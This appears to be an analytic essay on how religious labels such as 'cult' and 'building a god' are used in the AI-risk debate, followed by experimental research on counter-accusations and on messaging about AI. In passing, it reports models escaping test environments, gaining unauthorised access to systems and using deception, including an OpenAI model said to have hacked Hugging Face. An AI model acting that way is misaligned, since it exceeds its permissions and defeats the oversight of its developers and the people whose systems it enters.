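Miller had quoted Pope Leo XIV in the speech as an authority on the dangers of AI. In May 2026 the Pope published *Magnifica Humanitas*, an encyclical (a formal papal letter on the Church's teaching) about AI. According to the Vatican's announcement, *Encyclical Letter “Magnifica Humanitas” of Pope Leo XIV* (2026), he signed it on the 135th anniversary of *Rerum Novarum*, Leo XIII's letter on the condition of industrial workers. In a passage that Newport quotes, he asks everyone "to abandon the construction of yet another Tower of Babel" and to work together for the common good.

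In Genesis, the people of Babel start building a tower to reach heaven and make a name for themselves, and God stops them by confusing their language. Their fault is ambition, not worship of the tower, so a critic who repeats the Pope's image does not have to show that engineers secretly revere their machines. The image can also apply to a self-described toolmaker like Sankar, who escaped Miller's accusation by agreeing with it.

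The Pope also treated the builders differently from Miller. He addressed "everyone" and gave them something else to build. According to Wikipedia's article on *Magnifica Humanitas*, the guests when he presented the encyclical in person included Chris Olah, a co-founder of Anthropic, whom people should be shunning under Miller's policy. The invitation kept the two sides talking, though it doesn't show that the Church approves of Anthropic or that Olah changed his mind about anything.

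Critics can also use the image of Babel against safety advocates. Newport, a computer scientist who writes about technology and work, attacked "a new Tower of Babel built out of GPUs", the chips that run AI. In the same essay he mocked technology leaders for "cosplaying as solemn x-risk sages" ("x-risk" is short for existential risk). He sees their warnings as part of the religious fervour and thinks they should go back to making useful products. That is bad advice if Miller is right about the danger. The encyclical's line about Babel does not settle which of them is right.

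### The argument on LessWrong

Miller's list of cultists included readers of LessWrong. Kaj Sotala, a longtime contributor to the site, had expected to like the speech because he wanted someone to explain AI safety in terms that conservatives value. He complained that Miller was instead "demonizing anyone associated with building AI", including much of the safety community. He predicted that sympathetic listeners would discount the people who had done the most work on the technical problem and on governance. This would be a serious problem for Miller, because his warning about extinction rests on what he called 20 years of research. Rationalists did a good deal of that research, so listeners who think they are a cult have less reason to believe him.

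Miller replied that regulation and treaties would not be enough. He said people had to "morally stigmatize anyone associated with building AGI/ASI", which he called "the main lever of social power that we have". He thought technical safety work would never slow the companies down and was often "safety-washing". This explains why he wanted to shame safety researchers at the laboratories, but not why he included rationalists who, like Yudkowsky, want the laboratories to stop.

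When another commenter pressed him, he said that his phrase "common denominator" implied overlap between the groups, not total agreement. That is a poor defence, since a common denominator is something they all share. One reader defended him better, arguing that conservatives are sick of people lying to them by omission, and that many rationalists really are hostile to religion. A commenter replied that a 15-minute speech omits nearly everything, so whatever the speaker mentions gets emphasis. This commenter proposed saying that even liberals could see that reckless developers were setting up "a new Tower of Babel". The Pope used the same image eight months later.

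Sotala also disputed Miller's factual claim that the big AI companies want people to have their most intimate relationships with AI. He pointed out that OpenAI had seemed surprised when users mourned the warmth of an older model, and that Claude sometimes reminded people that it was a chatbot. He made an exception for Musk's company, which was selling AI companions, and after another reader mentioned Meta, he conceded that the claim partly applied there too. They could check this claim against the companies' products, but no one found a similar way to settle the dispute over the god-shaped hole.

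Habryka argued with Miller twice. Under a related post that quoted The Verge's article, they mostly discussed the tone of Miller's tweets rather than AI. Habryka thought the tweets were too insulting for Miller to count as a community member in good standing, and Miller answered that Twitter was for influence and persuasion.

Their exchange under the speech itself was more useful. Habryka agreed that people who build the most advanced AI deserve some stigma, but he wanted it limited to those responsible, not spread to everyone "associated with" the work, such as the makers of self-driving cars or people trying to stop AI. He most wanted the public to understand the risks accurately, which includes telling real risks from fake ones.

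Miller's best answer was to ask what people would do with that understanding. They could wait for the next election, but the companies would lobby against every bill in the meantime. He argued that stigma would work faster because it takes away developers' status even when nobody can cut their salaries. By the end, he called Habryka's position "very reasonable" and wished for a term to distinguish makers of safe, narrow AI from "those trying to build a Sand God".

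Miller had come close to making that distinction in the speech, where he asked for ostracism only of people trying to build superintelligence. But the passage about the cult undid it, because a charge about religion also covers everyone who shares an outlook, a forum or a circle of friends with those people.

In his earlier essay, Miller hoped a non-violent movement would stigmatize AI and cut it off from money and talent. As a precedent, he cited behaviour genetics research, which he thinks left-wing activists have held back by making it disreputable. A critic replied that, unlike AI, this was a niche subject with few economic incentives behind it. Nuclear power is a better precedent for Miller's argument, because public opposition slowed it even though governments and large companies wanted it.

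One of the intended targets, an alignment researcher at OpenAI, also replied in another LessWrong thread where Miller called for stigma. The researcher doubted that the tactic would work and said the thread did not make them want to talk to people who held such views. Their main complaint was that commenters had brought up the Nazi official Adolf Eichmann, so the reply is not a fair test of milder disapproval. Another participant suggested telling developers "The work you're doing is evil" without calling them evil themselves, because that leaves them room to change. The label "cultist" judges the person rather than the work. Miller still favored stigma because he thought ten years of polite conversation had failed, but he wanted to offer redemption to developers who left and blew the whistle on their employers.

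### What came of the speech

Miller judged the speech "pretty successful". He reported many good questions, follow-up from conservative media, and an interview with Joe Allen of *War Room*, the programme run by Trump's former strategist Steve Bannon. This shows interest, but he did not say what the questions were or name any official who had changed position.

The audience also agreed with much of Miller's speech before he gave it. Nguyen found that nearly half the panels were explicitly about technology and that almost every speaker distrusted the industry. Dean Ball, a former AI adviser in the Trump White House, told her that the hostility dated from years when conservatives believed technology companies were silencing them. Bannon closed the conference by warning of a "bottomless pit" and drew applause when he said he did not want people in Silicon Valley "making decisions for the American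 people". His complaint resembles Harris's that six people are deciding for eight billion, though Bannon does not mention gods in the remarks Nguyen quotes.

Miller's religious phrases spread more widely than his arguments. The Institute for Family Studies' *MAGA populists call for holy war against Big Tech* (2025) reposted the opening of Nguyen's article, including the line about apostates. *Silicon Valley Holy War?*, in The Nerd Reich, a newsletter hostile to technology billionaires, quoted the same line and asked, "Why aren't any Democrats talking like this?" Neither extract included Miller's case about extinction, which Nguyen had left out. The Nerd Reich called him only "one conservative activist" and did not mention that he came from the AI safety movement.

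That newsletter's question is slight evidence against another of Sotala's worries, that liberals would warm to AI once they heard conservatives denounce it as a liberal project. But it is only one newsletter, and Miller did give grounds for the worry. He says he does not want AI to become a partisan issue, yet he ended by accusing lobbyists of helping "our political enemies" to summon demons.

Some LessWrong readers were willing to work with national conservatives anyway, and one compared it to America's wartime alliance with the Soviet Union. Another expected the alliance to collapse, because many populists seemed to resent AI mainly for being "woke" and would be content with a chatbot that shared their politics. The same reader would have trusted the Catholic Church, whose views are more consistent. If that reader is right, opposition to idolatry is a sounder basis for an alliance than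 the culture war, because it would apply even to a chatbot that recited scripture.

Dean Ball, worried about the effect of such language, told Nguyen that conservatives could have a reasonable discussion about making chatbots safer for children, but not if their real aim was "a sort of religious war against technology and technologists". Legislators can compromise more easily over a safety test than over an idol, because people who think they are facing an idol usually want it destroyed. That may suit Miller, who wants superintelligence banned outright, but it is a problem for safety advocates who would accept less than a ban.

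## Joe Lonsdale's reversal of the charge

On 8 September 2026, Jacob Coxon, a 27-year-old researcher, announced in seven posts on X that he had resigned from Anthropic. He wrote that Anthropic and OpenAI, his previous employer, were "racing straight to self-improving superintelligence and gambling with our lives." Joe Lonsdale, a co-founder of Palantir, soon turned the accusation of god-building against the people giving such warnings. Coxon's claims were fairly specific, so readers can see which of his critics answered them.

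### What Coxon claimed

Coxon had worked on pretraining, the stage at which a large model acquires most of its abilities, for about three years, mostly at OpenAI. In *I Agree With Jacob*, the technology blogger paddo (2026) put the first post at 169 million views by 13 September. That was about 28 times as many as Jan Leike's similar warning got when he left OpenAI in 2024. Paddo thinks the difference was that senior people at the companies replied in agreement this time.

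| What Coxon claimed | What others said or did |
|---|---|
| People building AI believe it could kill everyone by the end of the decade, and executives play this down in public | Three Anthropic researchers backed his account publicly |
| The companies are racing toward AI that improves itself | Dario Amodei shared this concern, "including at Anthropic" |
| Anthropic keeps racing because it trusts nobody else to act responsibly | A colleague said competitive pressure keeps alarmed people building |
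| AI systems will soon be able to "hack anything" and gain real power | Both companies had reported break-outs that summer |
| The remedy may include a temporary ban on improving models | Amodei wanted a slower pace but no halt; Senator Bernie Sanders promised a bill to pause development |

Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, replied that Coxon was correct. He put the chance of AI killing everyone at "greater than 10% within the next decade", and Stanciuc (2026), in *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives*, reported that Hubinger admitted Anthropic had no plan yet. Because Hubinger was describing his own belief, his reply is excellent evidence for Coxon's first claim but much weaker evidence that the belief is right. Gilman (2026), in *Immanentizing the Eschaton, Nerd Edition*, passes on a critic's complaint that Hubinger had made the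 figure up, and paddo, who sympathises with Coxon, also calls it a belief and not a measurement. Gilman also shortens the forecast, writing that Hubinger gave those odds for "this decade", although Hubinger's ten years run to 2036.

Coxon's claim about hacking was better supported. Fortune's *'Gambling with our lives'* (2026), an Associated Press story, reports that OpenAI and Anthropic had announced, about a week apart, that their models had escaped from testing environments and gained unauthorised access to real computer systems. On 16 September, Yudkowsky, So8res and Sabien (2026), in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, listed such incidents as evidence for their side and added that OpenAI's first announcements had understated what happened. The escapes show that companies can temporarily lose control of a model, but not that a model could kill everyone or would try to.

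### Lonsdale's two replies

Lonsdale is now a venture capitalist. The Hoover Institution also credits him with co-founding two software companies and the University of Austin. He had earlier promoted Verdon's e/acc as a "cultural counterforce" to doomers. He first responded to the alarm by writing on X that industry leaders faced heavy responsibilities but that nobody needed to panic because matters were under control, according to iFeng's *针对AI末日论引发的恐慌，Palantir联合创始人公开回应“世界会好好的* (2026).

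That is a checkable claim about risk. The summer's break-outs count against it, though Lonsdale could answer that the companies found the problem, paused some of their tests and added safeguards.

In his interview with Jesse Watters on Fox News, Lonsdale turned from AI to the people warning about it. He reportedly described the alarm as a "coordinated campaign" led by people for whom AI is "their Messiah" and "their end of the world". These phrases circulated in a post by Watters and a repost on the blog ZeroHedge. It is unclear which are Lonsdale's own words and which are Watters's paraphrase, so the exact wording is weak evidence of what Lonsdale said.

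Lonsdale's accusation combines two charges that usually have different targets. Andreessen and others had long accused safety advocates of awaiting the end of the world, while Tegmark and Harris accused company founders of building a god. Lonsdale makes both charges against the people who warn about AI, and both fit some of them. Amodei expects AI to defeat most diseases and also fears that it could end in catastrophe, and Leahy's "utopists" hold much the same beliefs.

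Duncan's reporting is better evidence for the religious part of the charge than Lonsdale's phrases. He reports that nearly 500 people gathered in a Berkeley concert hall in December 2025 for a ceremony about humanity's possible extinction. A choir of 28 sang, and the chandeliers went out one by one. Many of those present worked for organisations trying to build AI or to restrain it. This was plainly a ritual, but the community's habits are not evidence of how a model will behave.

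The accusation fits other critics of AI badly. Semafor's *AI loses a Dallas debate* describes Lonsdale debating Joe Allen, the former "transhumanism editor" of Bannon's *War Room*, at an event for the new American right. Allen called data centres incubators for "algorithmic immigrants", but he also complained that technology was deranging children and that education was "slipping away". A parent can share those last two worries without believing that a Messiah or an apocalypse is coming.

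The word "Messiah" is also awkward for Lonsdale's circle. In April, Mother Jones (2026) reported that Peter Thiel, who co-founded Palantir with Lonsdale, and the Christian investors Katherine Boyle and Trae Stephens were defending technology as closer to a saviour than a demon. They held that Christians have a duty to embrace it because progress is good in itself. A safety advocate could fairly ask why a comparison with the Messiah discredits only those who fear the technology. This question has more force against Thiel than against Lonsdale, who need not answer for Thiel's theology.

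### Other explanations from Palantir

Two Palantir executives explained the panic differently that same week. One of them, Shyam Sankar, called doomerism a science-fiction fantasy (Bolt, 2026, *Palantir CTO Shyam Sankar Says AI Doomerism Is Silicon Valley’s Science-Fiction Fantasy*) and blamed effective altruism for stirring up fear (Kanchwala, 2026, *'Attempted Coup'*). A year earlier, he had told Miller that belief in AGI filled a "God-shaped hole". President Trump called the idea that AI could destroy humanity a "hoax".

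Alex Karp, Palantir's chief executive, gave a non-religious explanation for AI apocalypse hype. He suggested on CNBC that companies like Anthropic want the government to limit their liability for damage their models cause, and that only nationalisation could achieve this. In *Palantir CEO Says AI Apocalypse Hype Is Mostly About Dodging Liability*, Novak (2026) found most of Karp's performance bizarre but thought he made some sense on this point.

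Karp's theory and Lonsdale's imply different motives, since a company sheltering from lawsuits is acting out of calculation rather than devotion. Karp's is also easier to check, because a company that wants a cap on its liability eventually has to ask legislators for one. But it explains Coxon poorly, because he had left the company and gave up his equity two months before he would have received it.

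Palantir's founders and executives have a commercial interest in the public staying calm about AI. This is a reason to ask them for evidence, just as Anthropic's interest in looking responsible is a reason to ask Amodei for evidence.

### Evidence of a campaign

The claim of a "coordinated campaign" is separate from the religious one and has better support. The Wall Street Journal published an exclusive article quoting Coxon 18 minutes before his posts appeared, and three AI policy accounts shared the posts within 15 minutes. Paddo calls this an ordinary press embargo. *AI 'Whistleblower' Said He Had No Outside Help. Then the Receipts Dropped* (Smith, 2026), published on the conservative site RedState, added that a public relations firm was involved, although Coxon had denied having outside help. If Smith is right, people have less reason to trust any of Coxon's claims that they cannot confirm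 elsewhere.

Ben Goertzel, who develops AGI himself, makes a version of this charge in *Jacob Coxon and the Effective-Altruism Media-Hacking Playbook* (2026). He argues that Coxon belonged to an organised ideological movement before he joined either company. He grants that Coxon's fear "seems heartfelt". But if Coxon was already frightened when he arrived, his fear is weaker evidence of the danger he saw inside than it would be if he had changed his mind at work.

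This objection doesn't refute Coxon's claim about his colleagues' beliefs, because Hubinger and others confirmed the claim under their own names. Good publicity is also irrelevant to whether AI is dangerous, since publicists work for cancer charities as well as tobacco companies.

Claims about a larger campaign are harder to establish. Roytburg reports that David Sacks cited a poll as evidence that effective altruist money had turned Americans against AI. In that poll, 83 per cent of respondents in China thought AI's benefits outweighed its harms, against 39 per cent in the United States. But the two countries also differ in their press, politics and recent economic growth, so the comparison cannot isolate the effect of grants. The Washington Examiner's *From effective altruists to MAGA* (2026) examined a narrower question about particular people and money, namely whether the conservative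 leader of one organisation, Humans First, was the "witting or unwitting" face of a movement that effective altruists had launched.

The other side makes the same accusation in the same words. On the Effective Altruism Forum, Miller accused Trump, Sacks and the Department of War of a "coordinated campaign" to make effective altruism look treasonous, and said its motto was "Americanism, not Effective Altruism". The Philadelphia Inquirer reported that political committees with money from Meta, OpenAI and technology figures allied with Trump were attacking safety advocates as "doomers". Both sides raise money and plan their publicity, so coordination doesn't show which side is right about AI.

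### Thiel's Antichrist

Thiel had attacked advocates of restraint in religious terms a year before Lonsdale did. In lectures he began giving in San Francisco in September 2025, he discussed the Antichrist, the great deceiver whom many Christians expect before the end of the world. He argued that such a figure could win global power today by promising to save people from catastrophes, including those caused by AI. According to Huxiu's *研究员辞职警告AI可能毁灭人类 背后理性主义亚文化浮出水面* (2026), a Chinese version of Duncan's essay, he counted safety advocates, including Yudkowsky, in the Antichrist's legion. Thiel had helped to support some of the people he was denouncing, because he had funded the rationalist community for years.

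The secular core of Thiel's argument is that frightened people may accept a world government and then be unable to get rid of it. This is a reasonable worry about a worldwide ban on AI, since somebody would have to inspect data centres and punish violators. How serious it is depends on how much power the inspectors would need. Nuclear inspectors check reactors and fuel in many countries without governing them. If AI were much easier to hide than uranium, inspectors would have to intrude further, and Thiel's worry would be more serious.

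However, the argument does not depend on AI being safe. A tyrant can exploit a real danger as easily as an imaginary one, so Thiel could be right about the politics of fear even if Coxon was right about the dangers of AI.

The day before Coxon resigned, the Canadian politician Charlie Angus turned the image on Thiel. In *Peter Thiel Meets the Antichrist*, Angus (2026) recalls a 2023 statement in which leading AI experts said that reducing the risk of extinction should be a global priority. He then points to Thiel's own influence, counting 16 of his "handpicked men" who joined the Trump administration. It is fair to ask why Thiel has gathered so much power if he fears its concentration. Mother Jones applies a label, attributing the wider effort to "Christian zealotry". Neither reply addresses how to enforce a ban without giving the enforcers too much power.

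### Solnit and Ball blame the builders

A few days after Lonsdale's interview, the essayist Rebecca Solnit aimed the accusation at the industry again. The full title of her 19 September essay calls AI's builders "The Worshippers of Machines" and sets them against human beings. *Yes They Want to Kill Us* (Solnit, 2026) treats Coxon's resignation as a fire alarm but is more concerned with "the destruction afoot right now". One example is a data centre Amazon plans in Texas with its own gas plant, whose 35 turbines could generate 7.65 gigawatts. Another is an AI-assisted intelligence report about a Chinese ship, which one source told CNN was entirely false and "almost started a war".

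The gas plant is evidence that a company puts growth ahead of the climate, which doesn't require religious devotion. The false report is more relevant to Coxon's warning, because it suggests how AI could contribute to a disaster without being superintelligent. Solnit's main title is overstated. Coxon said that AI's builders keep going despite fearing it could kill everyone, which would be appallingly reckless but wouldn't mean they want people dead.

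In his essay, published in Prospect on 7 October, Ball complains that journalists hardly asked where Coxon's and Hubinger's claims came from, and he gives a good example. When Geoffrey Hinton told the BBC's *Newsnight* that Hubinger's figure was "not unreasonable", the presenter said only "Wow. Oh my god." Ball argues that the industry has spent years presenting its leaders as geniuses whose inventions nobody else can understand, and that they now seem to believe this themselves.

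He therefore thinks the real reply to them is about framing, not "the numbers or probabilities". This is risky advice, because the probability could still be 10 per cent even if the framing is self-serving. His history also doesn't fit his thesis well. The earlier warnings he lists came from the philosopher Nick Bostrom, the physicist Stephen Hawking, and Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who run a research institute. None of them was selling AI, so the companies did not invent the extinction story, though they may have spread it.

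Ball says the industry imposed the story on the public, while Lonsdale says the industry's critics organised it. Coxon's example partly supports both claims, since he came from the industry and attacked it.

The writers also wanted different things. Coxon was willing to consider a temporary ban. Lonsdale wanted people to stay calm, which iFeng likens to Trump's insistence on winning the AI race. Solnit wanted attention to shift to the harms that data centres and faulty software already cause, and Ball wanted the public to stop letting the industry set the terms. Solnit's accusation of worship and Coxon's warning lead to separate policies, since a government could limit gas plants in response to Solnit and still do nothing about superintelligence.

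### Who answered Coxon

Some critics did address what Coxon had said. Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist who has long doubted the industry's promises, told readers not to worry about extinction by 2030. But in *No, Anderson Cooper, AI is not going to kill all humans*, Marcus (2026) also distinguished what Coxon could know from what lay outside his expertise, and accepted him as a witness to thinking inside the two companies. He objected to people who lied about how long Coxon had worked there or called him a Democratic operative without real evidence.

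The political scientist Ian Bremmer made a milder version of the complaint about experience. In a reply quoted in Osterhout's *The Men Who Will Destroy Humanity* (2026), he was surprised that Coxon could be so definite "after six weeks on the job". Coxon had been at Anthropic only since the summer, but he had spent more than two years at OpenAI before that.

Hamiel (2026), in *Human Extinction and the AI Psychosis Factory*, sets out to address Coxon's statements directly, but also describes him as "huffing the fumes" of that factory. "Psychosis" serves the same purpose here as "cult" does elsewhere. Forlini (2026), in *An ex-Anthropic researcher claims that AI could kill us all*, objects that Coxon never says what people should do. This is only partly right. Coxon's sixth post raises a temporary ban, though he leaves open who would impose it and what would end it.

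The clearest use of the religious label came from Issues & Insights' *The Doomsday Cult Finds Its Latest Boogeyman* (2026). Its argument is about failed predictions, such as the biologist Paul Ehrlich's 1970 forecast of mass starvation. Like Thelot's list of failed prophecies, this justifies some initial doubt. But the editorial opens by quoting Coxon as saying "AI can kill us all by the end of the decade", which turns his report of what AI builders believe into his own prediction. It quotes the sentence correctly a few lines later but still responds only to the prediction. By then Hubinger had publicly confirmed that he and his colleagues believed AI could kill everyone.

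Religious labels displaced the question of risk in some places, including Lonsdale's interview, but not in the wider debate. Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026) describes lawmakers, investors and ordinary people asking why anyone would race toward a technology that its own builders fear. Amodei, who had published his case for a slower pace the day before, told CNN that he agreed with Coxon "much more than I disagree with him". Arguments about Coxon's employment, politics and publicist drew attention away from his claims at least as often as religious labels did. Johnston's study of the backlash fits this, since the "doomer cult" accusation was only one of nine lines of attack he found.

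Although Duncan's headings are about prophets and apostles, he gets closer to the question of risk than Lonsdale did. In Huxiu's version, he allows that Coxon may be sincere but objects that the people who assess AI and those who build it belong to one circle of 40 or 50 acquaintances. He wants compulsory declarations of interest, independent replication of results and outside supervision. Hubinger's 10 per cent is a guess from inside that circle, and outsiders with access to the models could start to test the reasons behind it.

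## What experiments show about answering an accusation with an accusation

Miller judged his speech a success from the questions and interviews that followed it. Nobody recorded even that kind of response to most of the other accusations. An experiment could give better evidence, because researchers would choose at random who hears the accusation and compare them with people who don't. Nobody seems to have published such an experiment on this counter-accusation. The closest evidence comes from studies of quarrels between governments, cheating games and other messages about AI.

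### Governments that answer "what about you?"

The largest relevant study is Wilfred Chow and Dov Levin's 2024 article in the journal *International Organization*, which is about whataboutism in foreign policy. "Whataboutism" is their term for answering a criticism by pointing to the critic's own misdeeds. *Appendix of Diplomacy of Whataboutism and U.S. Foreign Policy Attitudes* contains the full wording of their survey.

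In August and September 2021, 2,452 American adults read two stories set in 2027. In one, a foreign government had secretly given $60 million to a candidate in France's presidential election. In the other, it was holding refugees in overcrowded centres, amid reports of violence by guards, and planned to deport them. In both stories, the American government condemned the country and threatened to punish it. The country was Russia, Turkey or Germany, chosen at random.

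Each reader then saw one of five replies. The country declined to comment, denied the charge, or accused the United States of double standards. The accusation came in three versions, and the table shows how each changed readers' opinions compared with "no comment".

| America's own misdeed, according to the reply | Approval of the US government's behaviour | Support for sanctions |
|---|---|---|
| Similar and recent, such as interfering in 23 elections since 2000 | Down 18 points | Down 10 points |
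| Similar but old, such as interfering in elections between 1946 and 1959 | Down 13 points | Down 9 points |
| Unrelated: torturing terrorism suspects | Down 7 points | No significant change |

Approval fell by 22 points when Germany made the accusation and by 21 when Russia did, although Chow and Levin had expected Americans to listen more to a friendly country. The effects for Turkey were smaller and less consistent. One explanation is that Americans learn something about their own government from the accusation, so it matters less who makes it.

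In January 2022, researchers tested 3,200 more people and added replies from the American government. None of the replies made a significant difference in the election story. In the refugee story, admitting fault and describing reforms reduced the damage to approval by 11 points, and citing America's record of helping refugees reduced it by 8, but dismissing the accusation as a distraction didn't help.

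The counter-accusation worked mainly by making the critic look insincere. Chow and Levin attribute about 32 per cent of the lost approval to doubts that America cared about the issue, 12 per cent to doubts that it was the right country to police others, and 5 per cent to a belief that the two countries were morally equivalent. Those shares rest on strong statistical assumptions, but a small pretest with 425 people supports the same conclusion. Respondents were less likely to see America as morally superior when the misdeed cited was similar and recent than when it was old or unrelated, but the choice of misdeed made no difference to whether they thought America's criticism was justified. They seem to have judged the critic's standing separately from the criticism, as Aikin would hope.

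### Accusers who share the fault

In *Projection as an Interpersonal Influence Tactic* (2001), Rucker and Pratkanis studied people who accuse others of a fault they have themselves. They ran four experiments with 244 California students in all.

In the first experiment, students watched a video of three people playing a game. Every player promised to cooperate, but the scores showed that one was secretly competing and winning. Half the students also saw a player, B, angrily ask which of the others was lying. These students blamed B less and the other two more. The second experiment added questionnaires in which B had admitted to caring a lot about winning. In the third, students read about a border war between two invented countries, one of which had earlier accused the other of planning an attack. In the fourth, a student called Jack left a study group with a stolen chemistry exam, scored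 93, and in some versions told the teacher that classmates had cheated.

| Experiment | Students | Blame on the accuser, without and with the accusation | Blame on the accused, without and with the accusation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Game | 58 | 5.34, 3.97 | 3.73, 4.74 and 5.18, 5.56 (two players) |
| Game, with B's motives in doubt | 43, about half of whom read the suspicious version | 7.00, 5.63 | 3.70, 4.13 and 4.30, 4.98 (two players) |
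| Border war | 60 | One shared scale, where higher numbers blame the accused more | 4.50, 5.23 |
| Stolen exam | 83 | 7.67, then 6.50 or 6.32 depending on timing | 4.89, then 5.90 or 5.19 (students who took the exam home) |

All the scales run from 1 to 9. Doubts about B's motives made students blame B more overall, but the accusation still helped B by 1.37 points, the same as in the first experiment.

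UC Santa Cruz's *False accusations are a staple of wartime propaganda, expert says* (2001), a press release, overstates the effect by describing the accusers as "exonerated". Even after Jack accused his classmates, students still thought he was more likely to have cheated than the others who had taken the exam home. According to the press release, the tactic also worked despite evidence of the accuser's guilt, but in the border story this evidence was only "rumors" in the news media. Jack also told the teacher the truth about who had handed out the exam, so students may have been giving him credit for owning up to part of the story. The exact size of the effects is uncertain because the samples were small.

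The benefit was also narrow. The accusation changed none of the eight ratings of the two countries' general standing. Jack seemed more honest after accusing others, but no more moral, trustworthy or good. If the counter-charge works the same way, it might affect whom people call religious but not whom they trust on AI.

Students were poor at predicting the tactic's effect. When Rucker and Pratkanis described a similar case and asked what would happen, 76.8 per cent said the accusation would make the teacher more suspicious of the accuser. Most of them had just read about Jack accusing his classmates. People who are sure that name-calling never sways them, or that it always backfires, may also be wrong.

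These results give safety advocates no special advantage, because anyone who makes an accusation can benefit from it. Andreessen's cult charge may have drawn attention away from his own creed, just as the counter-charge draws attention away from the safety advocates' creed. Accusations can also harm bystanders. When Jack spoke up early, students' suspicion ratings rose from 2.84 to 3.50 even for classmates who had never seen the stolen exam. An engineer who thinks of AI as a tool may look a little more like a cultist after a speech such as Miller's.

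### What carries over to AI

Andreessen's two texts suit the tactic well, because he wrote both, and within months of each other. In a pretest by Chow and Levin, 53 per cent of respondents thought American election interference in the past decade was still relevant, against 35 per cent for the 2000s and 18 per cent for the 1990s. Yudkowsky's old enthusiasm for the singularity would therefore be a weak example.

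Most counter-charges fit the experiment less well. A government has one official record, but accelerationists are a loose group, so a safety advocate who answers Lonsdale by quoting Verdon's *Notes* is holding one man responsible for another's beliefs. Nobody has tested this kind of counter-charge, but it is probably weaker, since in the experiment even a government's own misdeeds did less damage when they were unrelated to the subject.

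Chow and Levin also told readers that independent fact-checkers had confirmed the accusation against America. No fact-checker could confirm that Larry Page worships machines the way one could confirm a $60 million payment. People can disagree even about documented conduct. When Chow and Levin described a country that endangered refugees and tolerated sexual assault in its detention centres, only two thirds of respondents called this a significant human rights violation. People would presumably disagree far more about whether Andreessen's manifesto is a creed.

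The two sides in the AI dispute also want different things from the public. A government accused of interfering in an election wants to be left alone, so it gains if people decide that everyone is equally bad and lose interest. Accelerationists who oppose regulation gain from the same reaction, but safety advocates need governments to act. If the counter-charge makes the cult charge look hypocritical and the public stops caring about either, the advocates have defended themselves but are no closer to a law. Chow and Levin measured support for criticizing and punishing the accused country, not support for anything that country proposed.

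Pointing out inconsistency can do good in other ways. *Interventions highlighting hypocrisy reduce collective blame of Muslims* (2018) reported that it made people less inclined to blame Muslims in general for individual acts of violence, and less hostile to them. Similarly, a safety advocate could ask someone who blames the whole movement for Yudkowsky's remarks about airstrikes whether every accelerationist must answer for Verdon. The advocate would then be encouraging the critic to drop an unfair judgement about a group, whereas someone who makes the counter-accusation is asking the audience to accept a second one.

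### Insults and reasons

In two earlier studies, one by van Eemeren, Garssen and Meuffels and a later one by Bhatia and Oaksford, people rated how reasonable short replies to an argument were. They usually found "you too" more reasonable than calling the speaker stupid or dishonest, but less reasonable than a reply that gave reasons. The differences were significant on political and personal topics but not on scientific ones, and the AI dispute is both political and scientific. The samples were small, and the ratings don't show whether a reply changed anyone's mind.

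Calling the other side a cult may also deepen the division between the camps. Psychologists have linked harsh blame to hostile political communication and ideological polarization, but people who already dislike each other also blame each other more harshly, so the link doesn't show which came first. *Strategies of Blaming on Social Media* (Hansson et al., 2023) tested experimentally how the wording of blame affects whether people retweet it. The experiment is relevant to phrases like "building a god", but a phrase can spread among people who already agree with it.

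### Tests of messages about AI

Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025), in *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, asked 1,063 Americans which of 18 messages would be most likely to make them act, such as by signing a petition. In each of fifteen rounds, participants saw four messages and picked the most and least compelling. Messages about jobs and children did best, and messages about existential risk did worst. The messages covered six themes, which did not include religion.

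Trippenbach and colleagues had only three messages for each theme, so a single message could distort the results. One about an AI therapist that made its user doubt "what's even real anymore" lowered the average for mental health. Respondents were also predicting what would move them, which Rucker and Pratkanis's students did badly.

In July and August 2026, the research firm Engagious showed messages about AI to focus groups of conservative and liberal men and women, who recorded their reactions as they listened (*Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests*, 2026). The first script cited Musk, Altman and Amodei to support its warning of catastrophe, which convinced liberals fairly well but not conservatives. The second script replaced the three executives with one of that summer's break-outs, in which an OpenAI model hacked others, including the AI company Hugging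 Face, and used deception. Conservatives then found the danger plausible, and many respondents were horrified.

The second script also admitted that AI risk sounds like science fiction. Respondents began mentioning *Terminator* and *2001: A Space Odyssey*, yet they took the risk more seriously than the first groups had. A safety advocate might similarly admit that fearing superintelligence resembles fearing an apocalypse, and then describe what an AI model did. But the researchers changed several things at once and report no sample size, so nobody can tell how much the admission helped.

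Engagious also tried a script for the other side. Respondents did not believe its promises of rapidly improving health, longevity and food production, even without being told that these promises were a creed. The counter-charge may therefore add little to the doubts of such an audience. A complaint about values, "AI is dehumanizing," scored much higher than the line it replaced, which said that AI makes people dumber.

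The best test of vocabulary is *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?* by Hou, Hao and colleagues (2026), who analysed answers from 815 Americans. Most of them read neutral articles about chatbots or recommendation systems. Half of these readers saw versions with human-sounding language, such as saying that models "think", and half saw versions without it. The wording made little or no difference to their views on 12 of 13 measures, and the result for the other was unclear.

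Another 97 people read articles about AI catastrophes. Afterwards they thought worse of AI's effect on society and had less confidence in safety testing. For views of AI's effect on society, the data fitted a real shift about 147,000 times better than no shift. This group had no comparison group of its own and showed no clear change in fears of losing control of AI. Still, Hou and colleagues suggest that what a text says may matter more than its style. "God" is a more loaded word than "think", so their result makes it only somewhat less likely that the religious label has much effect.

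### Why rising concern is not evidence for the tactic

By March 2026, many Americans were uneasy about AI. The Washington Times (2026) reported an NBC News poll in which 57 per cent of voters thought AI's drawbacks outweighed its benefits, while 34 per cent thought the opposite. Blue Rose Research (2026) surveyed 6,594 people and found that 57 per cent thought AI was moving too fast, although slightly more were optimistic about its future (44 per cent) than pessimistic (41 per cent). These figures don't show whether years of calling the AI companies a religion contributed to the unease.

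The timing doesn't support the claim that these counter-accusations worked. Farrell called Andreessen's manifesto a creed in 2023, and Leahy described the race to AGI as religious in 2024, but Gallup (2026) found that attitudes to AI improved for two years before cooling in 2026. Neither the improvement nor the cooling shows whether the counter-accusations worked, because we don't know how attitudes would have changed without them.

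Public apprehension about AI has other causes that are easier to find. In Quinnipiac University's *The Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), seven in ten Americans expected AI to cut jobs. Axios (2026) blamed the apprehension partly on AI executives' own predictions about jobs, along with data centres, energy costs and misuse. Gallup found that young adults had cooled most toward AI, and in the Axios figures, Gen Z respondents were the likeliest to expect AI to harm job opportunities and wages for people like them. Fear for entry-level jobs explains this pattern better than religious language about AI does.

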